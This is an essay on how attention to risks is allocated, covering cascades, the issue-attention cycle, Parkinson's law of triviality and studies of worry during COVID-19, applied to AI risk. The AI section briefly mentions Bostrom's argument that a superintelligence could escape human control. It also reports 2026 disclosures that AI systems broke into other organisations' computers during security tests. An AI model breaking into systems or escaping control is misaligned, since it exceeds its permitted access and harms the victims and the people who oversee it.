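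Sensible people can mislead each other without any pressure. Suppose each resident of a town has a private hint about whether a waste site is dangerous, with a two-thirds chance of being right. They state their opinions one after another, and trust their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two say "dangerous", a third person whose own hint is "safe" has two hints against one and should agree with them. The fourth person learns nothing from the third and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards.

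If the site is actually safe, the chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that they are both right is 4/9. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two people start again. The chance that the town ends up believing the wrong thing is therefore

(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5,

or 20%, no matter how many people live there. A town of 1,000 that pooled all its hints would almost never be wrong. The calculation is the same for a dangerous site that the first two people call safe, so cascades can produce neglect as easily as alarm. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the process can hide serious dangers and cost many lives, though most of their examples are scares.

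Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a chemical dump. They think alarm there in the late 1970s went far beyond the scientific evidence. By contrast, collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996 but attracted little attention.

Cascades often have organisers, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. These people pick out striking cases, compare them with past disasters and supply stories to journalists. For example, crisis hotlines encourage the belief that suicides rise around Christmas, when people are most willing to donate. The suicide rate is not unusually high then. Most of these campaigners believe what they say, and they can do a lot of good. If people who worry about global warming keep quiet for fear of seeming fanatical, a campaign can make it safe for them to speak.

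Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect officials from sudden public pressure with measures such as cost-benefit analysis, scientific peer review and a public database of risks. These measures would help most against false alarms about measurable hazards. When a danger has no agreed probability, officials might have no better information than the public, and protecting them from pressure could allow them to keep neglecting it.

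### Where the four accounts disagree

The accounts overlap, since all of them give dramatic events and the media an important role. They differ most over why attention falls.

| Account | What raises attention | What lowers it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Dramatic events | Discouragement, fear and boredom once people see the cost | Attention falls before people learn the cost, or returns to its original level |
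| Hilgartner and Bosk | Drama and skilled promoters | Competition from other problems | Attention falls just as fast when little else is happening |
| Kasperson and colleagues | Messages that grow stronger as people pass them on | Messages that people filter out or tone down | Reactions depend only on the physical harm |
| Kuran and Sunstein | Repetition and social pressure | Reliable information of one's own | Other people's opinions make no difference to what people believe or say |

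The figures on deaths and news coverage show that attention does not simply follow physical harm, but they fit all four accounts. Researchers could test the role of reputation by comparing what people say in public with what they say in anonymous surveys. If the two match, social pressure is probably not hiding many doubts. Researchers could test the role of competition by looking for moments when unrelated news suddenly takes up the available space.

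The accounts also lead to different advice. Kuran and Sunstein treat a scare about a minor hazard as an error that institutions should resist. For Kasperson and colleagues, public alarm can correct an expert assessment that left out things people care about, such as fairness and trust. How alarm spreads cannot show which view is right in a particular case, because a justified warning can spread the same way as a false one.

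### Terrorism as the country's top problem

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026), 46% named terrorism in October 2001, the month after the 9/11 attacks. In August 2026 less than 1% did.

This is a measure of priority, and other measures have fallen much less. Our World in Data notes that nearly six in ten Americans still call international terrorism a critical threat.

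The rise and fall looks like Downs's cycle. The organisations founded during the alarm have survived, as he would have predicted, including the Department of Homeland Security, created in 2002. Downs wrote only about domestic problems, but Petersen has also applied the model to foreign policy and terrorism.

However, the United States has had no attack on the scale of 9/11 since then, so the danger may have seemed smaller and people may have changed their priorities accordingly. Other problems have also taken terrorism's place. In January 2026, 32% of Americans named the government and politicians as the top problem, and since then the rising cost of living has drawn more concern. We can't tell from two figures 25 years apart whether people got bored, turned to competing problems or responded reasonably to fewer deaths. It would help to compare periods when terrorism killed similar numbers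 of people but the amount of other news differed.

### Do researchers neglect catastrophes?

Researchers also have limited time and funding. In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he made a similar point by comparing the number of academic papers on human extinction with the numbers on subjects such as dung beetles and snowboarding. The comparison suggests that the amount of research on a subject doesn't match how much is at stake.

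The number of papers on a subject is a weak measure of neglect, though. Someone who studies reactor safety, arms control or vaccines may help to prevent a catastrophe without writing about "human extinction". Dung beetles also matter to farming and ecology. More papers on extinction would help only if researchers had something useful to find out.

The subject has since grown quickly. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a large database in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped the documents by the number of references they shared and removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as ones using "existential risk" to describe an illness. Ten groups remained, covering subjects from pandemics to food security.

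The number of documents rose from about 10 a year in 2010 to over 150 in 2023, an average increase of about 23% a year. AI received the most emphasis, with climate change close behind. The count includes some irrelevant documents and misses many relevant ones that never use either phrase, so it is a better measure of the growth of a community with its own vocabulary than of how much research exists on catastrophes. That community is still small. Most of the work comes from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote much of it.

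Current events can redirect researchers as well as journalists. In 2020 the number of documents on catastrophic risk fell, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Papers on pandemics increased, while those on every other subject in the field stayed level or decreased. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers moved to COVID-19 from other catastrophic risks. This fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account better than Downs's, because researchers are unlikely to have all grown bored with the other subjects in the same year. The shift may also have been sensible, since work on pandemics had become more urgent.

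### Public attention to AI since 2014

Warnings about AI reached a wider audience in several waves. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine much more capable than people could escape their control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, published an open letter that called for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. AI researchers and other scientists signed it. At that point the danger was mostly hypothetical, and most of the people worried about it were specialists.

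The next wave followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which let millions of people try an advanced AI system. In March 2023 another open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.

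In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Company leaders later called for slower development so that regulation could catch up, but the US president opposed a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

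Some of this resembles Downs's cycle. For years a few experts were alarmed while most people paid little attention, and then dramatic events made the public notice. But Downs expected early alarm to come with confidence in a quick solution, and there is little sign of that. In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but around four in ten trusted neither main party to handle AI. People have also argued since the start of the latest alarm about what would be lost by slowing down, while Downs expected that argument to come later.

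A future AI catastrophe also lacks two of the three features that he thought a problem needed. Extinction would harm everyone rather than mainly a minority, and nobody has suffered from it yet. The subject is still exciting because companies keep releasing new systems. The second feature clearly fits, since many people and some very powerful companies benefit from AI.

Hilgartner and Bosk's account fits the series of waves better. They expected people promoting a problem to describe it in new ways as they competed for attention. Public debate about AI has moved from an imagined superintelligence to the race between companies, and then to jobs, data centres and systems that act outside their limits. The incidents of 2026 also fit the account of Kasperson and colleagues, who expected an event to cause more alarm when people could see it as a sign of worse to come. But they also expected the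 public to distrust an industry that reassures people about its products, and AI companies have often warned about theirs. The public may take these warnings as honest or as advertising for how powerful the systems are.

The organisers of the open letters resemble Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs. When well-known scientists signed the 2023 statement, they probably made it less embarrassing for others to express the same fear. That would explain why concern became more visible, but it doesn't show that it is mistaken. Some researchers may have started to worry only because respected colleagues did, while others may already have been worried.

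Famous letters and incidents are easy to remember, so a history based on them can exaggerate the peaks in attention and miss steady growth in between. A good test of Downs's theory would track one measure, such as the monthly number of news articles or internet searches about AI catastrophe, from before 2014 to the present. His theory predicts that the measure would fall after each peak but stay higher than it was before the peak. The yearly number of research documents on catastrophic risk has mostly grown, with an interruption in 2020 that probably had more to do with COVID-19 than with boredom.

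## What is the law of triviality, and does it apply to large technological risks?

People who think that minor issues crowd out serious ones often cite the law of triviality. It comes from *Parkinson's Law* (1957), in which the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson made fun of bureaucracy. In a chapter on finance committees, he claimed that the time spent on each agenda item is "in inverse proportion to the sum involved".

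### Parkinson's committee

Parkinson imagines a committee of eleven that has to approve a £10 million contract for a nuclear reactor. Four members, including the chairman, don't know what a reactor is, and three more don't know what it is for. Only two of the others have any idea what it should cost. One of them says he would have preferred different contractors. The other, Mr Brickworth, distrusts such a round figure and wonders why it includes so much for "contingencies". But to raise this he would first have to explain what a reactor is, and nobody there would admit to not knowing, so he says nothing. The committee approves the contract after two and a half minutes.

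The next item is a bicycle shed for the clerical staff. Members argue over whether the roof should be aluminium, asbestos or galvanised iron, and whether the staff deserve a shed. After 45 minutes they have perhaps saved £50. Then they turn to the coffee served at another committee's meetings. Everyone knows about coffee, so they discuss it for an hour and a quarter, ask for more information and put off the decision.

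Retellings give different sums, partly because Parkinson used different ones in the American edition.

| Item | British edition | American edition | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | £10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | 2½ minutes |
| Bicycle shed | £350 | $2,350 | 45 minutes |
| Coffee for a year | £21 | $57 | 75 minutes |

These figures don't fit the law as he worded it. If time were inversely proportional to cost, cost multiplied by time would be the same for every item. For the British shed it is 350 × 45 = 15,750, so the reactor would get about a tenth of a second and the coffee twelve and a half hours. The story only illustrates the looser claim that cheaper items take longer.

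In its full form, the law predicts that committees talk longest about fairly small sums and hurry past both the largest and the smallest. Parkinson supposed that members would think an item beneath their notice if it fell below a certain sum, which he called the point of vanishing interest. He guessed that this was about as much as a member would be willing to lose on a bet or give to charity. If it were £15, a £10 item might take no longer than the reactor, and a treasurer could save time by splitting a £26 item into one of £14 and another of £12.

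Parkinson made all this up. His account credits earlier research to a Dr Guggenheim and has a Professor McFission approve the reactor's design. A review in Time magazine compared him to the humorist Stephen Potter. Another reviewer thought that no department could run as Parkinson described, but that he had closely observed things that do happen. Many committee members recognise the story, which explains its popularity but is weak evidence for a law.

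### How "bikeshed" became a programmers' word

Poul-Henning Kamp, a developer of the free operating system FreeBSD, brought the story to programmers with an email to his fellow developers, *Why Should I Care What Color the Bikeshed Is?* (Kamp, 1999). He complained about an argument over the "sleep" command, which makes a program wait for a given number of seconds. Somebody had proposed that it should also accept fractions of a second, which would have made FreeBSD compatible with two related systems without breaking any existing programs. Developers still argued about the proposal for days, perhaps weeks, and gave it more attention than some of the project's real problems. Kamp called this a bike shed discussion, and programmers now call such arguments bikeshedding.

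Many people now think first of the colour of the shed, but that detail comes from Kamp's message. In Parkinson's chapter, the committee argues about the roof. Kamp also attributed to Parkinson the explanation that people don't try to understand the power plant because they assume somebody else has checked the details. That explanation isn't in the chapter, where members keep quiet because they don't understand the reactor or can't face explaining it.

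### Why would a committee talk longest about coffee?

People mostly speak about what they understand, and they want others to see them contributing. The members of Parkinson's committee feel uneasy about having said so little on the reactor, and try to make up for it when they discuss the shed. Kamp mentions a Danish expression, "setting your fingerprint", for the wish to point at something and say you did it. If members also assume an expert has checked the difficult item, they can leave it alone without feeling negligent. Email makes the problem worse, because a message may take a minute to write but every recipient has to spend time reading it.

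An invented example shows what follows if understanding is the main cause. Suppose that introducing an item takes two minutes, and that each member who feels competent to discuss it then speaks for four. If *n* members feel competent, the discussion lasts

2 + 4*n* minutes.

| Item | Cost | Members who feel competent | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | £10,000,000 | 1 | 6 minutes |
| Valve for the reactor | £350 | 1 | 6 minutes |
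| Bicycle shed | £350 | 9 | 38 minutes |
| Coffee | £21 | 11 | 46 minutes |
| Pay rise for all staff | £10,000,000 | 11 | 46 minutes |

The formula doesn't include cost. The reactor, the shed and the coffee still appear to fit Parkinson's law because the most expensive of the three is also the hardest to understand, but the valve and the pay rise don't fit it. If this explanation is right, committees neglect difficult subjects whether or not they are important, and an important subject that everyone understands can take up the whole meeting.

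*Breaking the Law of Triviality* (2024), a guide from the Government Finance Officers Association for people who prepare public budgets, also discusses why bikeshedding occurs. In an article on the same subject for ICMA, an association of local government managers, Shayne Kavanagh and Maria Church add two more causes. Decision-makers may talk about small matters to put off a painful argument about a large one, or because a cheap item is new, interesting or emotionally appealing. The second cause has little to do with how easy a subject is, and it could draw attention to a large danger as well as to a small expense.

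### What do real agendas show?

Direct tests of the law are rare. In *A Note on Committee Behaviour Patterns*, Jordan (1979) analysed 22 meetings of a local authority's committee and found no correlation between how trivial an item was and how long members discussed it. Items involving $3,000 and $7.8 million (in the local currency) each took about 25 minutes. An item involving $93,000 took two minutes, while one involving $74,000 took 35.

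The number of items on the agenda made a much clearer difference. In meetings with five items or fewer, each item took 26 minutes on average, compared with four and a half minutes in the one meeting with more than 30. The pattern was weaker in a second committee of the same authority. This fits Parkinson's better-known law, that work expands to fill the time available. A committee may therefore debate a small expense at length only because it has little else to do that day.

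Jordan thought that discussion probably depended on how well members understood a subject, but did not measure their understanding. The study compared triviality with discussion time for only one of the two committees, and it gives the cost and discussion time of only four items. This evidence shows that the law doesn't always hold, but is too limited to show how often it does.

Most of the evidence for the law is anecdotal. Steger (2026), a blogger, described a budget session of the city council in Richardson, Texas. The council spent eight to ten minutes on whether to move an annual event to another venue for $5,000. It spent a few minutes on a $200,000 economic study and did not discuss reducing the $129.5 million for staff. Kavanagh and Church mention a city with a $250 million budget whose council argued at length every year about giving $10,000, or 0.004% of the budget, to a local charity.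 Both cases resemble Parkinson's committee, but the writers chose them for that resemblance. Steger's figures also come from the first day of the budget talks, so the council may have discussed some of the larger items later.

The evidence from Chicago is more systematic. The Better Government Association found that the city's council spent a third of its time on ceremonial tributes (*One year in Johnson's City Council spends one third of its time on honorary resolutions*, 2024). However, Chicago does not limit these tributes, whereas New York gives each member one minute and Houston hears at most three presentations of up to ten minutes each. So the rules of a meeting may matter as much as the psychology of its members.

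Austin's council seems to have used its time more sensibly. *Analysis shows zoning time changes might not shorten council meetings* (Austin Monitor, 2009) describes a study of 21 of its meetings, only three of which had gone past midnight. The study attributed long meetings to large subjects such as the budget and a water treatment plant. It was meant to test whether starting planning hearings earlier would shorten meetings, so it did not compare the time spent on each item with the item's cost.

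Evidence from software projects, where the word "bikeshed" caught on, is mixed. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), small changes to a program usually go through few rounds of review. The opposite happened with the "sleep" command, but a small change can matter a lot, and a single round can be long. In *Characterizing Usability Issue Discussions in Open Source Software Projects*, Sanei and Cheng (2023) found that developers of five programs had extensive discussions about making them easier to use, mostly about efficiency and appearance. People may find it easier to comment on how a program looks than on deeper problems, but the result doesn't show that appearance mattered less.

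Programmers may also overestimate how common bikeshedding is, because an infuriating argument about a tiny change is easier to remember than the hundreds of tiny changes that went through without comment.

### Experiments on trivial choices

Sela and Berger (2012), in *Decision Quicksand*, studied why people get stuck on unimportant decisions. In one experiment, 121 online workers chose a paid task. Some believed their choice was final, which made it important, while others believed they could change it at any time. Some had two options, one clearly better, and others had four with no obvious best choice. In another experiment, 264 people imagined booking a flight for an important or an unimportant meeting. They all saw the same two flights, but some had to read the details in small, faint type. The table shows how many seconds people took on average.

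| | Easy choice | Difficult choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task, unimportant | 20 | 48 |
| Task, important | 29 | 41 |
| Flight, unimportant | 36 | 51 |
| Flight, important | 45 | 45 |

Difficulty slowed people down most when the decision was unimportant. Sela and Berger think people expect trivial choices to be easy, so when one turns out to be hard, they take this as a sign that it matters. People who read the faint type rated the unimportant flight decision as more important. When the researchers warned people that the type might be hard to read, the average decision time fell from 51 seconds to 37.5.

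The results of these experiments are almost the reverse of Parkinson's story, although people often cite them in support of it. His committee spends a long time on the shed because it is easy to understand, while the people in the experiments spent a long time on trivial choices because they were unexpectedly hard. When the choice was easy, they spent more time on the important decision. They also chose alone, so they had no colleagues to impress and no agenda to finish.

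A 2021 experiment by Ambroise Descamps, Sébastien Massoni and Lionel Page comes closer to the idea that people divide their effort badly. Participants gathered too much information when they needed only a little, and too little when they needed a lot. That could explain why people rush a complicated decision and linger over a simple one, though this experiment also studied individuals.

The best-known evidence about groups comes from a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus. They asked groups of four students to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. In some groups everyone had all the information, while in others each member had only part of it, and the best candidate's strengths were scattered among them. These latter groups could have identified him by pooling what they knew, but they usually failed to choose him, apparently because they talked mainly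 about what everybody already knew.

This can happen even if nobody wants to show off. Suppose that each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact known to only one member then comes up 30% of the time. If all four know it, it comes up

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

of the time. Brickworth's doubts about the reactor are like the fact that only one person knows, and everyone's opinions about coffee are like the shared one. But Stasser and Titus studied which facts come up during a single decision. They did not study how a group divides its time between large and small decisions, so their result supports part of the proposed explanation without testing the law itself.

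None of these studies ran a proper test, which would record many committee meetings, ask members beforehand how well they understood each item, and see whether that understanding or the item's cost better predicted how long they discussed it.

### Can two and a half minutes be enough?

A short discussion doesn't have to mean neglect. Before Parkinson's committee met, a sub-committee had reported on the reactor, a professor had approved the design and a consulting engineer had checked the schedule. Seven of the eleven committee members didn't know what a reactor was or what it was for, so another hour of discussion might not have improved the decision.

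Whether the members should have talked longer about the reactor depends on what the extra time would have achieved. They saved perhaps £50 by discussing the shed for 45 minutes. If the same time spent on the reactor had a one in 2,000 chance of cutting its cost by 1%, or £100,000, the expected saving would also have been £50. The members were right to talk about the shed if they knew so little about reactors that their chance was lower than that. But if Brickworth had even one chance in 100 of finding the saving, the expected gain would have been £1,000, and they should have discussed the reactor. Failing to discuss it would have been a worse mistake if the design had a flaw that could cause an accident.

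Delegation works when someone competent and independent has checked the hard item, and when anyone who still has doubts can raise them. Parkinson's committee had paid for expert advice, but the member best able to question it said nothing. Good and bad delegation both produce a short discussion, so its length can't be used to tell them apart. One would have to find out what happened before the meeting and whether anyone with doubts kept quiet.

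Most people can't judge whether an advanced AI system is safe. Leaving the question to specialists would make sense if people had good reason to think the specialists had answered it. That is hard to assume with AI, since the heads of several leading companies have themselves signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

### Is a dramatic danger a bicycle shed?

Some critics complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harm AI already does, and they sometimes cite the law of triviality. But the law predicts that people will neglect vast, complicated matters in favour of small, easy ones, as Parkinson's committee does with the reactor and the shed. Human extinction is more like the reactor, so the law would predict that people neglect it. The critics think this dramatic danger gets attention at the expense of moderate, well-documented harms.

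The two claims rest on different causes. Trivial subjects attract attention because everyone can say something about them, while dramatic ones do so because they are frightening or make a good story. American news organisations give heart disease little space, although it kills far more people than homicide does. Since most readers know what heart disease is, a preference for drama can explain this more easily than a lack of understanding can.

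Parkinson expected a committee to approve a nuclear reactor with little discussion. Yet by the late 1970s many Americans dreaded nuclear power, and its opponents were campaigning against it. Reactors had not become any simpler, but the public was thinking about a possible catastrophe rather than the technical contract that Parkinson's committee had considered.

The law may still help explain which parts of a large subject people discuss. A voter can have an opinion on whether the country should use nuclear power without knowing how engineers cool a reactor. Similarly, people can argue about whether AI will kill everyone without knowing how to test a system for dangerous abilities. A subject can therefore get plenty of attention while its hardest questions get very little.

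### Which AI topic is the bicycle shed?

Each side can use Parkinson's story against the other. Someone who fears extinction can say that arguments about a chatbot's manners or political opinions are the bicycle shed. Anyone can try a chatbot and complain about its answers, but few people can judge whether a more powerful system would stay under control. Someone who worries about present harms can reply that the robot uprising is the bicycle shed. Anyone who has seen a film about one can discuss it, but finding out whether a welfare agency's software wrongly accuses people of fraud takes statistics, legal knowledge and access to records.

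Both sides may be right about which subjects are easy to discuss, but they disagree about which subjects are trivial, and the law of triviality can't settle that. Parkinson could call the bicycle shed trivial because its price was on the agenda. People don't agree on the expected harm from AI extinction risk, because they dispute the probability. Calling the other side's topic a bicycle shed therefore assumes that the topic is trivial, which is what the comparison is supposed to show.

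Researchers could at least find out whether ease or drama attracts more attention. They would need subjects whose ease and drama vary independently, such as these four.

| Topic | Easy to discuss? | Dramatic? | If ease matters most | If drama matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot uprising | Yes | Yes | Much attention | Much attention |
| Whether chatbots are too polite | Yes | No | Much attention | Little attention |
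| How AI could help someone make a biological weapon | No | Yes | Little attention | Much attention |
| How to check welfare software for errors | No | No | Little attention | Little attention |

Comparing a robot uprising with the welfare software can't show whether drama or ease of discussion better explains the attention each gets, because both explanations predict the same result. Comparing polite chatbots with biological weapons is more useful because the explanations predict different results. People would have to rate how dramatic each topic seemed and how competent they felt to discuss it before anyone counted articles or minutes of debate. Otherwise, researchers could describe whatever got the most attention as easy or dramatic afterwards.

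An experiment could go further by changing how well people understand a subject. Kavanagh and Church recommend giving councillors a one-page summary of each large, complicated budget item. Researchers could give some groups a similar page on how specialists test AI systems for dangerous abilities, give other groups an equally long page on something else, and then let every group choose what to discuss. If people avoid the subject because they don't understand it, the groups that read the summary should spend more time on it. If they avoid it because it is dull, the summary would make little difference, but a report of a frightening accident might get them to discuss it more.

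## Does attention to one danger reduce concern about others?

Journalists and politicians who turn to a new danger have less time for old ones, but the public may still worry about the old ones just as much. The psychologist Elke Weber, however, proposed the finite pool of worry hypothesis: people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. Writers often date the hypothesis to her 2006 paper on why global warming alarmed so few people, but Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, trace it to a chapter she published in 1997.

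According to a rival hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, people who give more attention to one threat give less to others but may worry about them as much as before. One frightening event may also make people more worried about everything, which psychologists call affect generalisation.

Early support for Weber came from the recession that began in 2008. Evensen and colleagues cite her *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (2010) and a study by Lorraine Whitmarsh as evidence that economic worries displaced concern about the climate. People expressed their reduced concern as doubt that climate change was real or serious. However, a recession also makes climate policies harder to afford, which gives people a motive to doubt that the policies are needed. COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened people in many countries at once, although it also did economic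 damage.

### Climate concern during COVID-19

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, and 1,858 of them answered again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change is had not changed significantly. On the fourth, people rated climate change as slightly less serious for themselves and their families, a drop of 0.1 on a five-point scale. They had also become slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it.

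The survey also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world as a whole, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% climate change.

Meanwhile people were talking about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues analysed about 124 million tweets sent from known locations in the UK. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145% of them contained the word "climate", compared with 0.064% between March and August 2020. A share can fall just because people tweet more about something else, but that is unlikely to explain all of this drop. If people had kept tweeting about the climate as before and merely added tweets about the pandemic, the added tweets would have had to make up

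1 − 0.064/0.145 ≈ 56%

of the total. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5%, although many others must have discussed the pandemic without using the word. The earlier period may also have been unusual, since it included the school climate strikes and the Australian bushfires.

Those events could have hidden a real effect on concern too. If the strikes and fires made people more concerned in 2019 and the pandemic then made them less concerned, two surveys 14 months apart might find no change. Evensen and colleagues checked whether views changed differently among people who had heard of these events, and found no significant link. The surveys are also limited because they asked people how serious and real they thought climate change was, but not how worried they felt.

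Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, did ask about worry. They studied the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic, and found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. This is evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Weber, one of the researchers, had proposed.

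An earlier poster about the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. As the number of COVID-19 cases rose, people also worried more about terrorism, although they paid less attention to it. As Twitter users and journalists paid more attention to COVID-19, they also paid more attention to the economy and unemployment, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. So a new danger can draw attention to related problems and away from unrelated ones.

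Because Sisco and colleagues followed the same people over time, the fact that some people are generally more anxious than others can't explain their result. Something else, such as months of bad news, could still have raised worry about both COVID-19 and climate change. People who saw the two as similar might also have transferred their worry from one to the other, but the team found that this did not fully explain the link.

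Other European surveys had mostly similar results. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) used a large German household survey and found that people became more concerned about health and the economy but no less concerned about the climate. Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024), in *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, with a slight rise during the pandemic, and people who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. They concluded that one fear reinforces the other, but the same pattern would appear if some people were simply more prone to worry about any danger.

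*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts. The evidence that attention is limited is more consistent. For example, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

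### Why do the Twitter studies disagree?

The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, by contrast, concluded that their evidence supported a "finite pool of worry", the idea that growing worry about one danger reduces worry about others. They analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger.

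*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeated the analysis with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It measured emotion with three standard word lists and allowed for news coverage of the climate, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 US election. Fear and anxiety in climate tweets again fell when COVID-19 surged, though the link weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

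The number of tweets measures only attention. The evidence about worry comes from their tone, which can change without anybody becoming less worried, because different people may be tweeting. Suppose worried members of the public send a total of 50 climate tweets a day, and environmental organisations send another 50. Fear appears in 80% of the public's tweets and 20% of the organisations', so 50 of the 100 tweets express fear. Then the pandemic starts, and the public sends only 25 climate tweets a day while the organisations still send 50. Now 30 of 75 tweets express fear, so the share has dropped from 50% to 40%, even though each person may be as frightened as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts over time, and even then people might express less fear in public than they feel.

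Surveys can mislead in the other direction, because a question about climate change makes people think about it. Suppose a woman thought about the climate for ten minutes a day before the pandemic and five minutes a day during it, but felt quite worried each time. She would give the same answer in both surveys, although she spent half as much time worrying. The surveys suggest that people did not change their minds about climate change, and the tweets suggest that it troubled them less often. These findings are compatible, and the disagreement is partly over whether "less worry" should mean feeling less worried when asked or worrying less often.

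### What a few seconds of attention can do

If people pay less attention to a danger, they might eventually think it less serious. In four experiments reported in *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*, Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020) showed people pictures of environmental risks, such as water pollution and melting ice caps, and led them to pay more attention to some pictures than to others.

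In the first experiment, students saw ten pictures of risks, each ten times for one second. They had to press one key for one particular picture and another key for the rest, so they saw all the risks for equally long but had to look out for only one. In the second, people had to check whether two of the four pictures were upside down. In the third, a white rectangle flashed for 0.15 seconds where one of two pictures was about to appear. In the fourth, people watched a stream of letters for an X while one picture appeared next to the letters and another on the far side of the screen.

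| How the researchers directed attention | Participants | Severity of attended risks | Severity of other risks | Budget priority of attended risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking out for one picture in ten | 105 | 4.37 out of 6 | 4.09 out of 6 | Higher |
| Checking two pictures in four | 85 | 4.08 out of 6 | 3.78 out of 6 | Higher |
| A flash beside one of two pictures | 128 | 55% chose it as more severe | 45% | No clear difference |
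| Watching letters near one of two pictures | 100 | 61% chose it as more severe | 39% | No clear difference |

People also found the risks they focused on more frightening and more distinctive. Mrkva and colleagues think attention makes a risk stand out, which makes it more frightening, and that the fear makes it seem more severe. Their statistical analysis fits that order but doesn't prove it, because they did not change fear or distinctiveness separately.

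In the first experiment, participants also chose one risk to write to their member of Congress about. They chose the risk they had been looking out for 17% of the time, and each of the others 9% of the time on average. However, the briefer kinds of attention in the last two experiments had no clear effect on how people ranked the risks for government spending. In the second experiment, the effect on fear shrank after people spent several minutes answering other questions, but the effect on severity did not clearly change.

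The experiments can't show whether attention to one risk lowers concern about others. Every group that rated the risks had its attention directed to some of them, so the gap in ratings could have arisen because those risks seemed worse, the others seemed milder, or both. In the last two experiments, people had to choose between two risks, so more people choosing one meant fewer choosing the other.

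Leaf Van Boven argued in University of Colorado Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) that a threat seems less risky when people are too distracted to notice it. Yet after months of such distraction, people in the British survey thought climate change was about as serious as before. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. After hearing about it for decades, people may not need reminders to stay concerned. If so, concern about newer dangers could fall more when attention shifts, because fewer people have settled views about them. The studies of the pandemic didn't test this with AI or engineered viruses.

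### The distraction argument about AI

Many critics claim that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday and deal with present risks. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued similarly in *Scientific American* that year. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called the extinction story a diversion by some of the people who put money into AI companies, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A committee of the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*.

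Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, took the same view in November 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her as saying that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. The paper argues that warnings of extinction are speculative because none of the expected precursors, such as AI systems that pursue their own aims, has appeared. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 made that argument harder to defend.

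In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. He meant that it was too early to work on the problem, which is slightly different from arguing that the worry crowds out more urgent work. Someone could agree with him and still think the worry harmless, or could think that extinction is a real danger but that talk of it still has this crowding-out effect.

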